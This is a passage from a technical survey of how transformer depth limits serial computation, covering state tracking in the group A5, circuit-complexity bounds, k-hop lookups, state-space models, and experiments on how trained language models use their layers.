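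In A5 every rearrangement is even, so the same count gives no information about the answer. The accuracy ceiling is again 1/60, which is no better than blind guessing because there are only 60 possible answers. Following random sequences in A5 is therefore maximally serial under the same conjecture.

### Why A5 has no partial shortcut

Suppose a shallow circuit were right on a fraction 1/60 + δ of random sequences in A5, for some small δ > 0. He and colleagues show how to use it to build a shallow circuit that solves every sequence. Given *g*1, …, *gn*, the new circuit draws random elements *h*0, …, *hn* from the group and replaces each *gi* with the inverse of *h*(*i*−1), then *gi*, then *hi*. In the product, each *h* between two neighbouring terms cancels. If the right answer to the original sequence is *y*, the right answer to the new one is therefore the inverse of *h*0, then *y*, then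 *hn*. Removing *h*0 and *hn* from the old circuit's answer gives an estimate of *y*.

The disguised sequence is completely random whatever the original was, so the old circuit is no more likely to err on a hard sequence than on an average one. A single estimate is still nearly useless, so the new circuit makes a number of estimates proportional to *n*/δ² in parallel and counts how often each of the 60 answers occurs.

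The old circuit may give a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. But after the disguise, the pattern of mistakes relative to the right answer is the same for every sequence, so the new circuit can store this pattern and choose the answer that best fits the counts.

Only one answer can fit, because if two did, shifting the pattern by some move *u* other than the identity would leave it nearly unchanged. The same would be true of any version of *u* made by renumbering the positions with an even rearrangement, and of every combination of these moves. In A5 the combinations include all 60 moves, so the pattern would be nearly uniform and the old circuit's accuracy would be too close to 1/60 to have the assumed advantage. In S5 the combinations may include only the 60 even moves, which is why a shallow circuit can be twice as accurate as random guessing there.

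With enough estimates, mistakes become so unlikely that one fixed choice of the random moves works for every sequence of length *n*. The new circuit can store that choice, so it would solve the word problem of A5 exactly in constant depth, contradicting the conjecture.

The ceiling of 1/60 thus depends on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. He and colleagues assume a slightly stronger form. The usual conjecture implies that any family of shallow circuits for A5 fails at infinitely many lengths, while they assume that any such family fails at every sufficiently large length. Under the usual form, their bound would hold at infinitely many lengths, but perhaps not at every large one.

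They trace the bound to *Shielding circuits with groups* (Miles and Viola, 2014). Miles and Viola prove that if TC0 differs from NC1, TC0 circuits can barely distinguish a random sequence of elements of A5 from a random sequence with a chosen product, at infinitely many lengths. A circuit that predicted the product better than chance could tell the two apart.

Miles and Viola prove a similar result for AC0 circuits without any conjecture. Their result still holds if the circuit also has up to about (log *n*)² majority gates. TC0 circuits can have polynomially many majority gates, and for them the proof needs the conjecture.

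He et al. also test language models on competition mathematics problems, but no one has shown the highest accuracy a shallow circuit could reach on them.

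## How many layers a given number of steps needs

If TC0 differs from NC1, no model with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through sequences of moves of every length. But the number of layers can grow very slowly with the number of moves, because repeatedly combining neighbouring moves in pairs reduces *n* moves to one in about log2 *n* rounds.

### Combining moves in pairs

Suppose the cups start as A B C D E and someone makes eight swaps, exchanging positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, 1 and 5, 2 and 4, 1 and 2, and finally 3 and 5. The table shows what each block of swaps does to a row that starts as A B C D E.

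| Round | Blocks and their effects |
|---|---|
| 1 | Swaps 1–2: B C A D E. Swaps 3–4: A B D E C. Swaps 5–6: E D C B A. Swaps 7–8: B A E D C |
| 2 | Swaps 1–4: B C D E A. Swaps 5–8: D E A B C |
| 3 | Swaps 1–8: E A B C D |

Joining two blocks means applying the later block's rearrangement to the earlier block's row. In round 3, D E A B C means that the cups in positions 4 and 5 move to the front. Doing this to B C D E A gives E A B C D, the same result as making the eight swaps one at a time.

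Composition is associative, so regrouping the swaps without reordering them gives the same result. For example, (*g*1 *g*2)(*g*3 *g*4) is the same rearrangement as ((*g*1 *g*2) *g*3) *g*4. Joining eight swaps takes seven combinations either way, but regrouping shortens the longest chain of dependent combinations from seven to three.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) describe this scheme for a transformer in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. Position *t* starts with move *t*. In layer *l*, it reads the vector 2^(*l*−1) positions earlier and combines that vector with its own, which gives it the combined effect of the last 2^*l* moves. Position 8, for example, reads position 7 in layer 1, position 6 in layer 2 and position 4 in layer 3. All positions do this at once, so the model also finds the order of the cups after every earlier move.

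In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu and colleagues prove that the method works for any machine with a finite number of states. For each block, the network stores a table that gives the final state for every possible starting state. The depth grows with log *n*, the vector length with the number of states, and the feed-forward width with the square of the number of states.

A shortcut here means a solution with far fewer layers than steps. Its width must stay polynomial, which rules out looking up long blocks of moves in a huge table.

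Some machines take even less depth to track. One example is a robot in a corridor that moves one cell left or right at each step and stays put when a wall blocks it. Liu and colleagues show that two layers are enough to track the robot's position for any number of cells and steps, if the network can take maxima as well as averages.

### Whether training finds the pairwise method

Liu and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 moves from 19 machines, including ones that generate A5 and S5. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy on new sequences of the same length. Groups in which the order of moves matters required deeper networks. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes rose and then fell.

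High accuracy alone does not show which method a model uses, so Li, Guo and Andreas examined small language models that they had trained on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. They used a simple classifier to read the current arrangement from the model's vectors after each layer. The share of positions where the classifier succeeded grew roughly exponentially with each layer. That fits the pairwise scheme, in which each layer doubles the length of the blocks. Tracking one move per layer would have produced linear growth.

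Some of the models first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, then found the rest of the answer in pairs. Models of both kinds were accurate up to about the training length and failed abruptly beyond it. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that a model using a given algorithm must show such patterns, but that the patterns do not prove a model uses it.

Other trained networks match the theory less well. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) reports experiments on sequences of 64 steps, for which the theory predicts a threshold of six layers. Training succeeded for more than half of the machines, but the smallest depth that worked was not always six. For some machines, even the deepest networks missed the target accuracy.

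A few newer architectures build the pairing into the network, so the number of rounds grows with the input. *Log-Depth Recurrent Language Modeling* (2026) applies this design to predicting text. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) reports that a similar model tracked five cups with low error on sequences much longer than its training sequences, and did better than GPT-2 and the recurrent model Mamba.

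### Following a chain of links

The same doubling works when each step follows a link. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task called *k*-hop. One hop goes from a token to its previous occurrence and then one place to the right. In the sequence *b a e b c a b e b d e a*, the final *a* previously occurred in place 6, so the first hop leads to the *b* in place 7. That *b* previously occurred in place 4, so the second hop leads to the *c* in place 5.

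A transformer can find the first hop for every position at once. If position 12 then holds a pointer to position 7, and position 7 holds a pointer to position 5, position 12 can copy position 7's pointer to complete its second hop. Each later layer doubles the distance again, to four hops, then eight, and so on. Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log2 *k*⌋ + 2 layers are enough for *k* hops, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This gives 6 layers for 16 hops and 11 for a thousand. The network needs only one attention head per layer and vectors of constant length.

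The transformer does much more work than someone following the chain by hand, because every position computes its own hops and most of them are irrelevant to the answer. Recurrent networks, which read the tokens in order and keep a summary of limited size, cannot use this parallel approach. Sanford and colleagues prove that they need either *k* layers or a width of at least about *N*/*k*^6, where *N* is the length of the sequence.

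The argument that a transformer needs at least about log *k* layers depends on a conjecture about distributed computing, in which many machines with little memory exchange messages in rounds. The conjecture is that these machines need about log *N* rounds to distinguish one ring of *N* nodes from two rings of *N*/2. Sanford and colleagues show that the machines can simulate a transformer using a constant number of rounds per layer. If the conjecture is true, a transformer whose width is well below *k* needs depth of at least order log *k* when *k* grows as a power of *N*, up to √*N*.

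Sanford and colleagues also trained networks with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens and between 0 and 16 hops. Six layers handled up to 16 hops, five layers up to 8, and four layers up to 4, as the formula predicts. The training data included every number of hops, so the experiment measures how depth limits what networks learn but does not test transfer from few hops to many.

### Extra layers against extra width

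The network in Liu and colleagues' proof has different weights for every sequence length, and it omits the residual connections that add each layer's input to its output. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) remove both restrictions. They prove that a network with one set of weights can recognize a given regular language at any length *n*. The network applies the same block of eight layers log2 *n* times (rounded up), which is called looping, and then applies nine further layers.

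If the weights can differ from layer to layer, 4⌈log2 *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough to follow five cups through *n* moves. A model with 32 layers can then handle 64 moves, and one with 80 layers can handle 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, the values without the rounding.

A transformer with 2⌈log2 *n*⌉ + 18 layers can solve graph connectivity by looking for midpoints, where *n* is the number of nodes. It needs *n*² tokens to describe the graph and another *n*³ blank tokens, one for each combination of start, midpoint and end. Context length therefore limits the size of the graph more than depth does, since 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes, but a graph with 99 nodes nearly fills a context of a million tokens.

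Extra width, by contrast, makes the circuit larger without making it deeper. A wider layer has more numbers to multiply and add, but majority gates can still do the additions in constant depth. If the width *w* is at most a fixed power of *n*, the number of gates stays polynomial. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width stays in TC0, as long as a program with about log *n* bits of memory can compute its weights. The same holds for blank tokens, which add positions but not layers.

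They also measured both effects by training networks on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 elements of A5. For each network, they recorded the last position where accuracy was at least 95 percent and kept the best of several runs.

- With a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the results fit the line *d* = 4.8 log2 *n* − 15.8, where *d* is the number of layers. About five more layers doubled the length.
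- With 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024, they fit *n* = 7.2 log2 *w* − 41.7. Doubling the width added about seven elements.

Going from 6 to 24 layers quadruples the number of weights in the layers, and going from width 512 to 1,024 does roughly the same. On the fitted lines, the extra layers raise the length from 23 to about 310, while the extra width raises it to 30. The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is also close to the 4 in the theoretical construction. The evidence on width is more limited because it covers only four widths at a single depth. It also shows only what networks learned in training, and a wide network might be able to express more.

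### Lower bounds that need no conjecture

For feed-forward networks without attention, researchers can prove, without assuming anything about TC0, that greater depth can reduce the width a network needs. Telgarsky did so in 2016 with functions that oscillate rapidly. A few units can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so that both halves produce the same values. Each further layer folds it again and doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph, so twenty folds produce a zigzag with about a million pieces. A network with a single hidden layer gains at most one piece per unit, so it would need about a million units. In the same year, Eldan and Shamir found a function that a small three-layer network can approximate, but that a two-layer network can approximate only if its width is exponential in the number of inputs.

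Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, explain that extending such results to four or more layers, for functions that do not oscillate wildly, runs into unsolved problems about circuits. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that fixed-precision transformers can solve more problems with greater depth. The proof translates transformers into a small programming language based on counting, in which each additional level of nesting makes new problems solvable.

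Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound for a task on which the pairwise method fails. The prompt lists *L* functions as tables, and the model has to look up a value in one table, use the result to look up a value in the next, and so on. From the second table on, each lookup also depends on part of a query at the end of the prompt. The prompt lists the tables in the reverse of the order in which the model needs them.

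The model cannot combine two neighbouring tables in advance, because the right combination depends on the query. The query comes after the tables, so the positions that hold the tables cannot read it. The last position can still do the lookups in order, and a small network with *L* + 1 layers is enough. In an encoder, a transformer in which every position can read every other, about log *L* layers are enough.

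With only *L* layers, Chen and colleagues prove that the model fails whenever

*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*)),

where *H* is the number of attention heads per layer, *d* the dimension of each head, *p* the number of bits per number, and *n* the length of the prompt. *L* may grow no faster than roughly log log *n*. The product *Hdp* measures how much information a position can take in during one layer.

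In their proof, Chen and colleagues treat each table as sending messages to the tables after it. In one layer, a table can receive at most 2*Hdp* bits for each of its own tokens from any earlier table. Later tables are much shorter than earlier ones, so they can receive only a small part of their contents. At each layer, the researchers keep a large set of possible tables that have produced identical messages so far. After *L* layers, this set still includes two versions of the table needed last that differ in the queried entry. The last position has received the same messages in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

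This result does not depend on any conjecture, but it applies only to extremely long prompts. At a million tokens, the bound excludes no real network. For one layer, the exponent 2^(−4) is 1/16, so the threshold is a million to the power 1/16, or about 2.4. For two layers it falls to about 1.06. Even a single head of dimension 1 with 16-bit numbers has a product of 16, which is above both thresholds.

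Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates the prompt length at which the bound would begin to apply to existing models. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers and a product of 57,344, which gives about 10^(10^34.4) tokens, a number with more than 10^34 digits. For Qwen-2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, the length is about 10^(10^77.8) tokens. Even a single layer as wide as those of the 7B model would require about 10^76 tokens.

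The proof guarantees failure only from these lengths onward, and real networks may fail much earlier. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) gives a sharper bound for a single layer computing *f*(*g*(*x*)) from tables of *f* and *g*. The last position has to read the table of *f* before *g*(*x*) has been computed, so it has to take in information about every entry, which is about *m* log2 *m* bits for *m* entries. A layer with a product of 57,344 would reach this limit at about 4,700 entries, which fit easily in a modern context. No comparably sharp bound is known for networks with many layers.

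*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends these arguments to models that save computation by replacing some full-attention layers with linear attention, which does not compare every pair of tokens. It proves that, on Chen and colleagues' task, even a number of linear-attention layers exponential in *L*² cannot make up for one missing layer of full attention.

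### A model with 100 layers and a million tokens

The table below gives the number of layers that each construction in this section uses. For the last task, this number grows linearly with the number of lookups.

| Task | Layers that are enough | Size 16 | Size 100 | Size 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following *k* links in a sequence | ⌊log2 *k*⌋ + 2 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Following five cups through *n* moves | 4⌈log2 *n*⌉ + 5 | 21 | 33 | 45 |
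| Connectivity among *n* nodes, with blank tokens | 2⌈log2 *n*⌉ + 18 | 26 | 32 | 38 |
| Lookups in *L* tables, with the query last | *L* + 1 | 17 | 101 | 1,001 |

For a million moves of the five cups, the formula gives 85 layers. With the right weights, a model with 100 layers could therefore follow the cups through any sequence that fits in a context of a million tokens. The conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1 is not by itself a reason to think that such a model cannot track a thousand swaps in one pass.

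A real model needs more layers than the formula suggests. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses every layer for this one task, and it assumes that attention puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. A language model also needs layers to work out from the text which cups change places and to state the answer. Even the small networks that Merrill and Sabharwal trained only on A5 handled sequences of just a few hundred elements with 24 layers.

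Tasks with no known shortcut may need many more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that log-depth transformers cannot evaluate arbitrary circuits unless P equals NC, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth of at most a fixed power of log *n*. The obvious method evaluates a circuit one level at a time. If each level takes at least one layer, 100 layers can handle at most 100 levels, but the description of a circuit with a thousand levels fits easily in the context. Nobody has proved that a 100-layer network of realistic width cannot do better on inputs of this size. Doubling the number of levels doubles the layers that the level-by-level method needs, whereas following the cups through twice as many moves takes only four more layers.

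## The argument from fixed depth to failed transfer

The results on circuits support an argument that one-pass models cannot always transfer from easy problems to hard ones. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One forward pass has a fixed serial depth, whatever the input.
2. The serial depth that the task requires grows without limit as its instances get harder.
3. Training changes a model's weights but not its number of layers.
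4. Therefore every one-pass model fails beyond some difficulty, however well it fits easier instances.

Suppose each layer is equivalent to *c* levels of gates, so a model with *L* layers has depth *cL*, and suppose instances of size *n* require depth *d*(*n*). When *d*(*n*) exceeds *cL*, no setting of the weights solves every instance of size *n*. This does not depend on the training data, so it applies equally to a model trained on the hard instances themselves. It also holds for any fixed *L*, so adding layers only increases the size at which the model fails.

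The required depth *d*(*n*) is defined for circuits of polynomial size. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) points out that a shallow network can often replace a deep one if its width can grow exponentially. For example, it could try every possible series of intermediate results at once and check all the steps in parallel. For 20 moves in A5, which has 60 elements, it would have to check about 4 × 10^35 series.

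### Networks whose depth grows with the input

The first premise holds for transformers but not for every neural network. A recurrent network updates a state at each token with a formula such as

*h*(*i*) = sgn(*A* *h*(*i*−1) + *B* *x*(*i*)),

where *x*(*i*) is the current token, *A* and *B* are matrices of weights, and sgn keeps only the sign of each number. Every update needs the result of the previous one, so even a single layer carries out *n* dependent steps on *n* tokens. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove that one layer of this kind can follow five cups through any number of moves.

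But hardware cannot easily run these updates in parallel. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba also carry a state from token to token, but they leave out the sign function so that the updates can run in parallel. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal prove that S4 and Mamba stay in TC0, as transformers do. Mamba's update scales each number in the state separately, so a long series of updates reduces to multiplying ordinary numbers, which a constant-depth circuit can do. If the update can instead use any matrix that depends on the token, one layer can follow the cups, and hardware can still run the updates in parallel by combining the matrices in pairs.

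Experiments support this division. *Structured Linear CDEs* (2025) compares several designs on sequences of 3 to 20 elements of A5. An LSTM, a common recurrent network, exceeded 90 percent accuracy with one layer at every length, while Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) reports that one or two layers are enough for a newer parallel design that updates its state with ratios of linear functions.

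The third premise is true almost by definition, but training can change how many passes a model makes. A model that learns to write out intermediate results before answering no longer answers in one pass, so the argument does not apply to it.

### Whether the task needs more depth

The second premise is the least certain. For the five-cup task, it depends on the unproved conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. If the conjecture is false, the argument fails for this task.

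Someone who doubts the conjecture can apply the argument to circuit evaluation, a harder task. The argument then requires only that TC0 differs from P, which is a weaker assumption because P contains NC1. They can also assume that the model stores every number in a fixed number of bits. Li and colleagues' bound then places one pass in AC0, and following five cups is provably outside AC0. But this version of the argument depends on the model being unable to count. A 16-bit number with 11 significant binary digits can represent every whole number up to 2,048, so the loss of precision may not matter on shorter inputs.

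One-pass models might fail even if the conjecture is false, because the constant-depth circuits could be enormous and training might never find weights that implement them.

The argument matters more if familiar tasks contain the cup problem, and Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal show that chess does. Their task is to work out the final position from a list that gives only the starting square and destination of each move. They place a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8 to e8, and translate each rearrangement of five cups into a series of chess moves. Swapping the pieces on a8 and c8, for example, takes six black moves, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. The rook ends on a8 exactly when the first cup returns to its original position, and deciding whether it does is as hard as any problem in NC1.

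The wording of a task can change its difficulty. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal note that one published test of tracking objects in text is not as hard as the cup problem, but that a variant in a different format is as hard.

The chess proof shows only that a shallow circuit must get some games wrong. A model could still be right about nearly all real games, which do not look like the ones constructed in the proof. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues accept this limitation for their own examples of serial tasks, which include simulating colliding particles and answering mathematical questions. A parallel method may handle most instances of these tasks that occur in practice.

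Random sequences in A5 are an exception, because the ceiling for them is barely above guessing if the conjecture holds for every large length. But the proof by He and colleagues relies on the structure of A5, so it does not apply to chess or mathematics.

Approximate answers may also be good enough. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning, where a system can limit the depth it needs by estimating future rewards only a certain number of steps ahead. But they also construct decision problems in which even an approximately optimal choice requires serial computation.

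Deciding whether the first cup has returned to its starting position is as hard as determining the full arrangement of the cups, even though the answer is less detailed. A model that always answers "no" is right on four out of five random sequences, so 80 percent accuracy on this question would not show that the model tracks the cups at all.

### Why short sequences do not reveal the limit

The argument shows that a limit exists but not where it is. For the five cups, the limit could be longer than any sequence of interest. Finding it requires measuring accuracy on long sequences, not just short ones.

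A network could combine up to 30 moves correctly and give the same fixed answer to every longer sequence. On random sequences in A5, its accuracy would be perfect up to 30 moves and 1/60 on longer sequences. No test with 30 moves or fewer could distinguish it from a network that has learned a general method. If the first two premises are true, no one-pass network has a general method, so every such network with perfect accuracy on short sequences must fail at some greater length.

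This holds even when memorization is ruled out. There are about 1.7 × 10^14 sequences of eight elements of A5, and He and colleagues trained their networks on about 1.5 million sequences of that length. A network that correctly answers new sequences of eight elements must be computing the answer, but it may still have too few layers to do so for sixteen.

### The test with labels at every position

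A study by He and colleagues measured how far small transformers can track products in A5 in one pass. The networks had 2, 4 or 8 layers, vectors of 512 numbers and eight attention heads per layer. The researchers trained separate networks for each sequence length, so each was tested on sequences of the length it was trained on. Following Li and colleagues, they also gave the networks the correct running product as a training label at every position.

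This setting is more favourable than easy-to-hard transfer. If a network fails here, it is not because it saw only easy instances or received no feedback on intermediate results.

At 64 elements, where accuracy with four layers had collapsed, networks with eight layers still reached 0.886.

The researchers also recorded the tracked prefix, the longest initial part of a sequence in which accuracy is at least 0.9 at every position. Each position reads only itself and earlier positions, so one long sequence also tests all shorter lengths. The tracked prefix was about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Training on longer sequences left it about the same for networks with two and four layers.

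The table compares these values with two simple rules. In the first, the prefix doubles with each layer, as pairwise composition permits. In the second, it grows with the square of the number of layers.

| Layers, *L* | Accuracy on whole sequences | Tracked prefix | Doubling per layer, 2^*L* | Quadratic growth, 2*L*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Collapses at 16 elements | About 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | Collapses at 64 elements | About 30 | 16 | 32 |
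| 8 | 0.886 at 64 elements | About 110 | 256 | 128 |

The prefix grows close to quadratically with the number of layers. Going from four layers to eight multiplied it by about 3.7, whereas doubling with each added layer would have multiplied it by 16.

The networks with two and four layers went further than doubling predicts, so some of their layers must have combined more than two blocks of moves at a time. The deeper networks gained less from each layer. On average, each layer multiplied the length by 2.8 in the two-layer networks, 2.3 in the four-layer networks and 1.8 in the eight-layer networks.

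Three depths are too few to establish how the prefix grows. The value for eight layers may also be too low. He and colleagues found that their training budget was insufficient for sequences of 256 elements, so the longest reliable length was 128, which is not far above 110. Training also seems to have limited some of the eight-layer networks. Those trained on 64 elements scored just under 0.9 on whole sequences, although networks of the same size tracked about 110 elements.

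Testing a network with 16 layers would distinguish the two patterns much better. The network would track about 400 elements if the prefix grew by the same factor again, and 65,536 if the prefix doubled with each layer.

Merrill and Sabharwal fitted a line to their own A5 experiments, on which about five extra layers double the length. On that line, eight layers of the same width track only 31 elements, compared with about 110 for He and colleagues. The setups differed, and Merrill and Sabharwal required 95 percent accuracy instead of 90. It is therefore uncertain how quickly trained networks gain length from extra layers, but in both experiments the length grew more slowly than doubling with every layer.

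### A failure that is not a depth limit

He and colleagues repeated the test on two other groups with 60 elements, where a constant depth is enough for any length. Four-layer networks learned to follow Z60, a dial with 60 positions, through 128 turns. On A4×Z5, which combines the group of four cups with a five-position dial, they reached only 1/4.

The networks had learned the part of the answer that depends only on counting. This part includes the dial's position and some information about the cups' arrangement. Four cups can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each even rearrangement either leaves these three pairings in place or rotates them. The rotations add up like turns of a three-position dial, so tracking them requires only counting.

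The total rotation and the dial's position together identify one of 15 groups of four possible answers. Averaged over positions from the 16th onward, the networks chose the right group at least 99.9 percent of the time and the right answer within it about a quarter of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

To find the exact answer, a network would have to reinterpret each move according to how far the pairings had rotated before it and then count again, which the networks did not learn to do.

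Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal had found a similar problem in 2024, also with labels at every position. They measured the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90 percent accuracy at each length. For transformers, this number rose with length on A5, as the theory predicts, but it also rose on A4×Z5. They suggest that transformers either cannot express the constant-depth solution, possibly because they cover only part of TC0, or can express it but have difficulty learning it.

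He and colleagues favour the second explanation. Li and colleagues' result that constant-depth transformers can compute everything in TC0 supports it, but only if the vectors can grow with the input. The result does not show that four layers of width 512 are enough for A4×Z5 at 128 elements.

In either case, needing more layers for longer sequences does not prove that the task itself requires more depth. The theory gives a reason to expect this need on A5, but the networks may have failed there on sequences that their depth could handle, because training did not find weights that would have tracked them.

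The choice of labels can also cause failure. When He and colleagues trained networks only on the final answer, accuracy stayed at chance for every group and length. Networks trained with labels at every position solved eight turns of the 60-position dial, but these networks did not, so their results would not have shown that A5 is harder than the dial.

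## What extra layers do in trained language models

Adding layers to a network also adds weights, so a deeper network may do better only because it is larger. Researchers can separate the effect of depth from the effect of size by comparing networks with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers.

### Depth at a fixed size

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, built three families of language models, with 41, 134 and 374 million weights. Within each family, the deeper models had narrower feed-forward networks, while attention stayed the same. They trained every model on about 131 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on four tasks that require combining familiar words and structures in new ways.

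Fixing the total number of weights limits how deep the models can be. If the vectors have length *d* and the feed-forward network has *f* hidden units, a layer has about 4*d*² weights in attention and 2*df* in the feed-forward network. The usual choice of *f* = 4*d* makes the total 12*d*². With twice as many layers, each layer can have only 6*d*², so *f* must fall to *d*. With three times as many, attention alone uses up all the weights. Petty and colleagues found that models predicted text less well once *f* was below *d*, so the experiment gives no information about networks more than twice as deep as usual.

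Within this range, depth helped at first and then made little difference. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 1.6 to 2 times as high in a one-layer model as in the best model in its family. On three of the four tasks, accuracy on new combinations stopped improving after two to six layers. When Petty and colleagues compared models that predicted text equally well, deeper models kept an advantage, but only up to six layers.

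In one of the tasks, COGS, models must produce a formal representation of a sentence's meaning. Some test sentences use a familiar word in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as an object when it appeared only as a subject in training. Others have a new structure, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in training. Extra layers helped with the new roles but hardly at all with the new structures, which are a closer test of easy-to-hard transfer. Even the deepest models in the largest family kept failing on the new structures, so a lack of layers is unlikely to be the cause.

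Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a larger effect of depth on computer-generated school mathematics problems. Each problem defines a set of quantities in terms of one another, in random order, and the model must find one of them. The models write out a solution that calculates only the quantities they need. Although a 4-layer network with vectors of length 1,920 was twice as large as a 16-layer network with vectors of length 576, the 16-layer network solved problems with more steps.

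This is surprising, because writing out the steps should reduce the depth that each token needs. But before writing the first line, the model has to determine which quantities the answer depends on, which means tracing a chain of definitions back from the question with no written steps to use. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's vectors and found that it had identified the necessary quantities before it began to write. They attribute the need for depth to this hidden planning.

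### Several hops in one pass

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) studied questions that a model must answer without writing any steps. They trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on text about invented people and relations. The text contained every individual fact, such as who Jennifer's instructor is, and a sample of questions that combine facts, such as who the teacher of Jennifer's instructor is. A question that combines *k* relations takes *k* hops. The tests used new questions.

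With 500 people and 20 relations, 20,000 two-hop questions were enough for nearly perfect accuracy. Three hops took 200,000 questions, and four took two million. With one million four-hop questions, accuracy was only 6 percent. More questions were needed mainly because the number of possible combinations of relations rose from 400 for two hops to 160,000 for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two places, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops.

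They also trained shallower networks on a smaller set of 250 people and 10 relations, with amounts of data that were enough for a 12-layer network. The table gives their accuracy on new questions.

| Hops | Training questions | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

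Each additional hop required one more layer to pass 90 percent. However, the experiment covers only three values of *k*, and the shallower networks also had fewer weights. Once a network had enough layers, making it larger did not reduce the data it needed. GPT-2 models with up to 770 million weights needed 20,000 questions for three hops and 80,000 for four.

To see how the four-hop model worked, Yao and colleagues replaced its vector at one layer with the vector from a question with a different intermediate person. The first intermediate person mattered mainly in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and later ones in higher layers. The model was therefore looking up one person after another, not combining relations in pairs the way a network can combine cup swaps. This is probably because a combined relation takes much more information to store. It has to give an answer for every person,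 which takes about 660 bits for 100 people, compared with 7 bits for a rearrangement of five cups.

Yao and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of relations, a model needs at least *k*/(8*pdH*) layers to answer a question with *k* hops, where *p* is the number of bits per number, *d* the vector length and *H* the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the attention weights do not depend on the person in the question. Their 12-layer model has *d* = 768 and *H* = 12. With 16-bit numbers, the bound requires a second layer only above about 1.2 million hops, so it cannot explain why four hops took five layers.

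Training on easier questions as well reduced the amount of hard data needed. On the larger dataset, 32,000 two-hop, 100,000 three-hop and 100,000 four-hop questions were enough when training started with the two-hop questions and added longer ones in stages. Mixing all the questions from the start helped much less.

### How pretrained models use their later layers

Large language models have many more layers than these small networks. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B school mathematics problems and skipped individual layers by leaving out what each one adds to the vectors. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what later layers computed, both at the current token and at later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the prediction of the current token but had little effect on later tokens.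 The second half therefore seems mostly to adjust the next token's probabilities rather than compute results that the model reuses.

If the model ran longer chains of computation on harder questions, its later layers should matter more for those questions. Csordás and colleagues found that later layers did not matter more for harder competition problems or for questions with more hops. But their score counts only a layer's effects on later tokens, so it may miss a chain that ends at the position where the model gives its answer. The networks of Yao and colleagues did all their lookups at that position.

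Csordás and colleagues also used linear maps to predict the vectors of a 48-layer Qwen model from those of a 28-layer one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more layers.

Training seems to partly determine whether a model uses more layers for later steps of a calculation. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did so. They used still more layers when they were not trained to predict the text of the question, and this change also raised accuracy from 41 to 48 percent on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly did not have this effect.

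*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the analysis to Qwen-2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers. Hu and colleagues looked for the layer at which a model switches from mostly erasing information from its vectors to strengthening what is already there. In the 64-layer model, this happened at layer 43 on questions about everyday situations and at layer 46 on both school and competition mathematics. In a version trained to write long chains of thought, it happened at layer 42 on everyday questions and school mathematics, and at layer 46 on competition mathematics. They conclude that such models reason better because they write more, not because they compute more deeply at each token.

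Two other measures show that intermediate predictions in the original 64-layer model start to resemble the final one between layers 57 and 61. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. These results are weaker evidence for any particular number of wasted layers than for the claim that harder problems do not make a model use more of its depth.

### Multiplication and the layout of digits

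Language models have often failed at multiplication, even though it is in TC0. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, and that its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger numbers. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products whose sizes required at most nine single-digit multiplications. The model was almost perfect on new products of these sizes but failed on larger ones.

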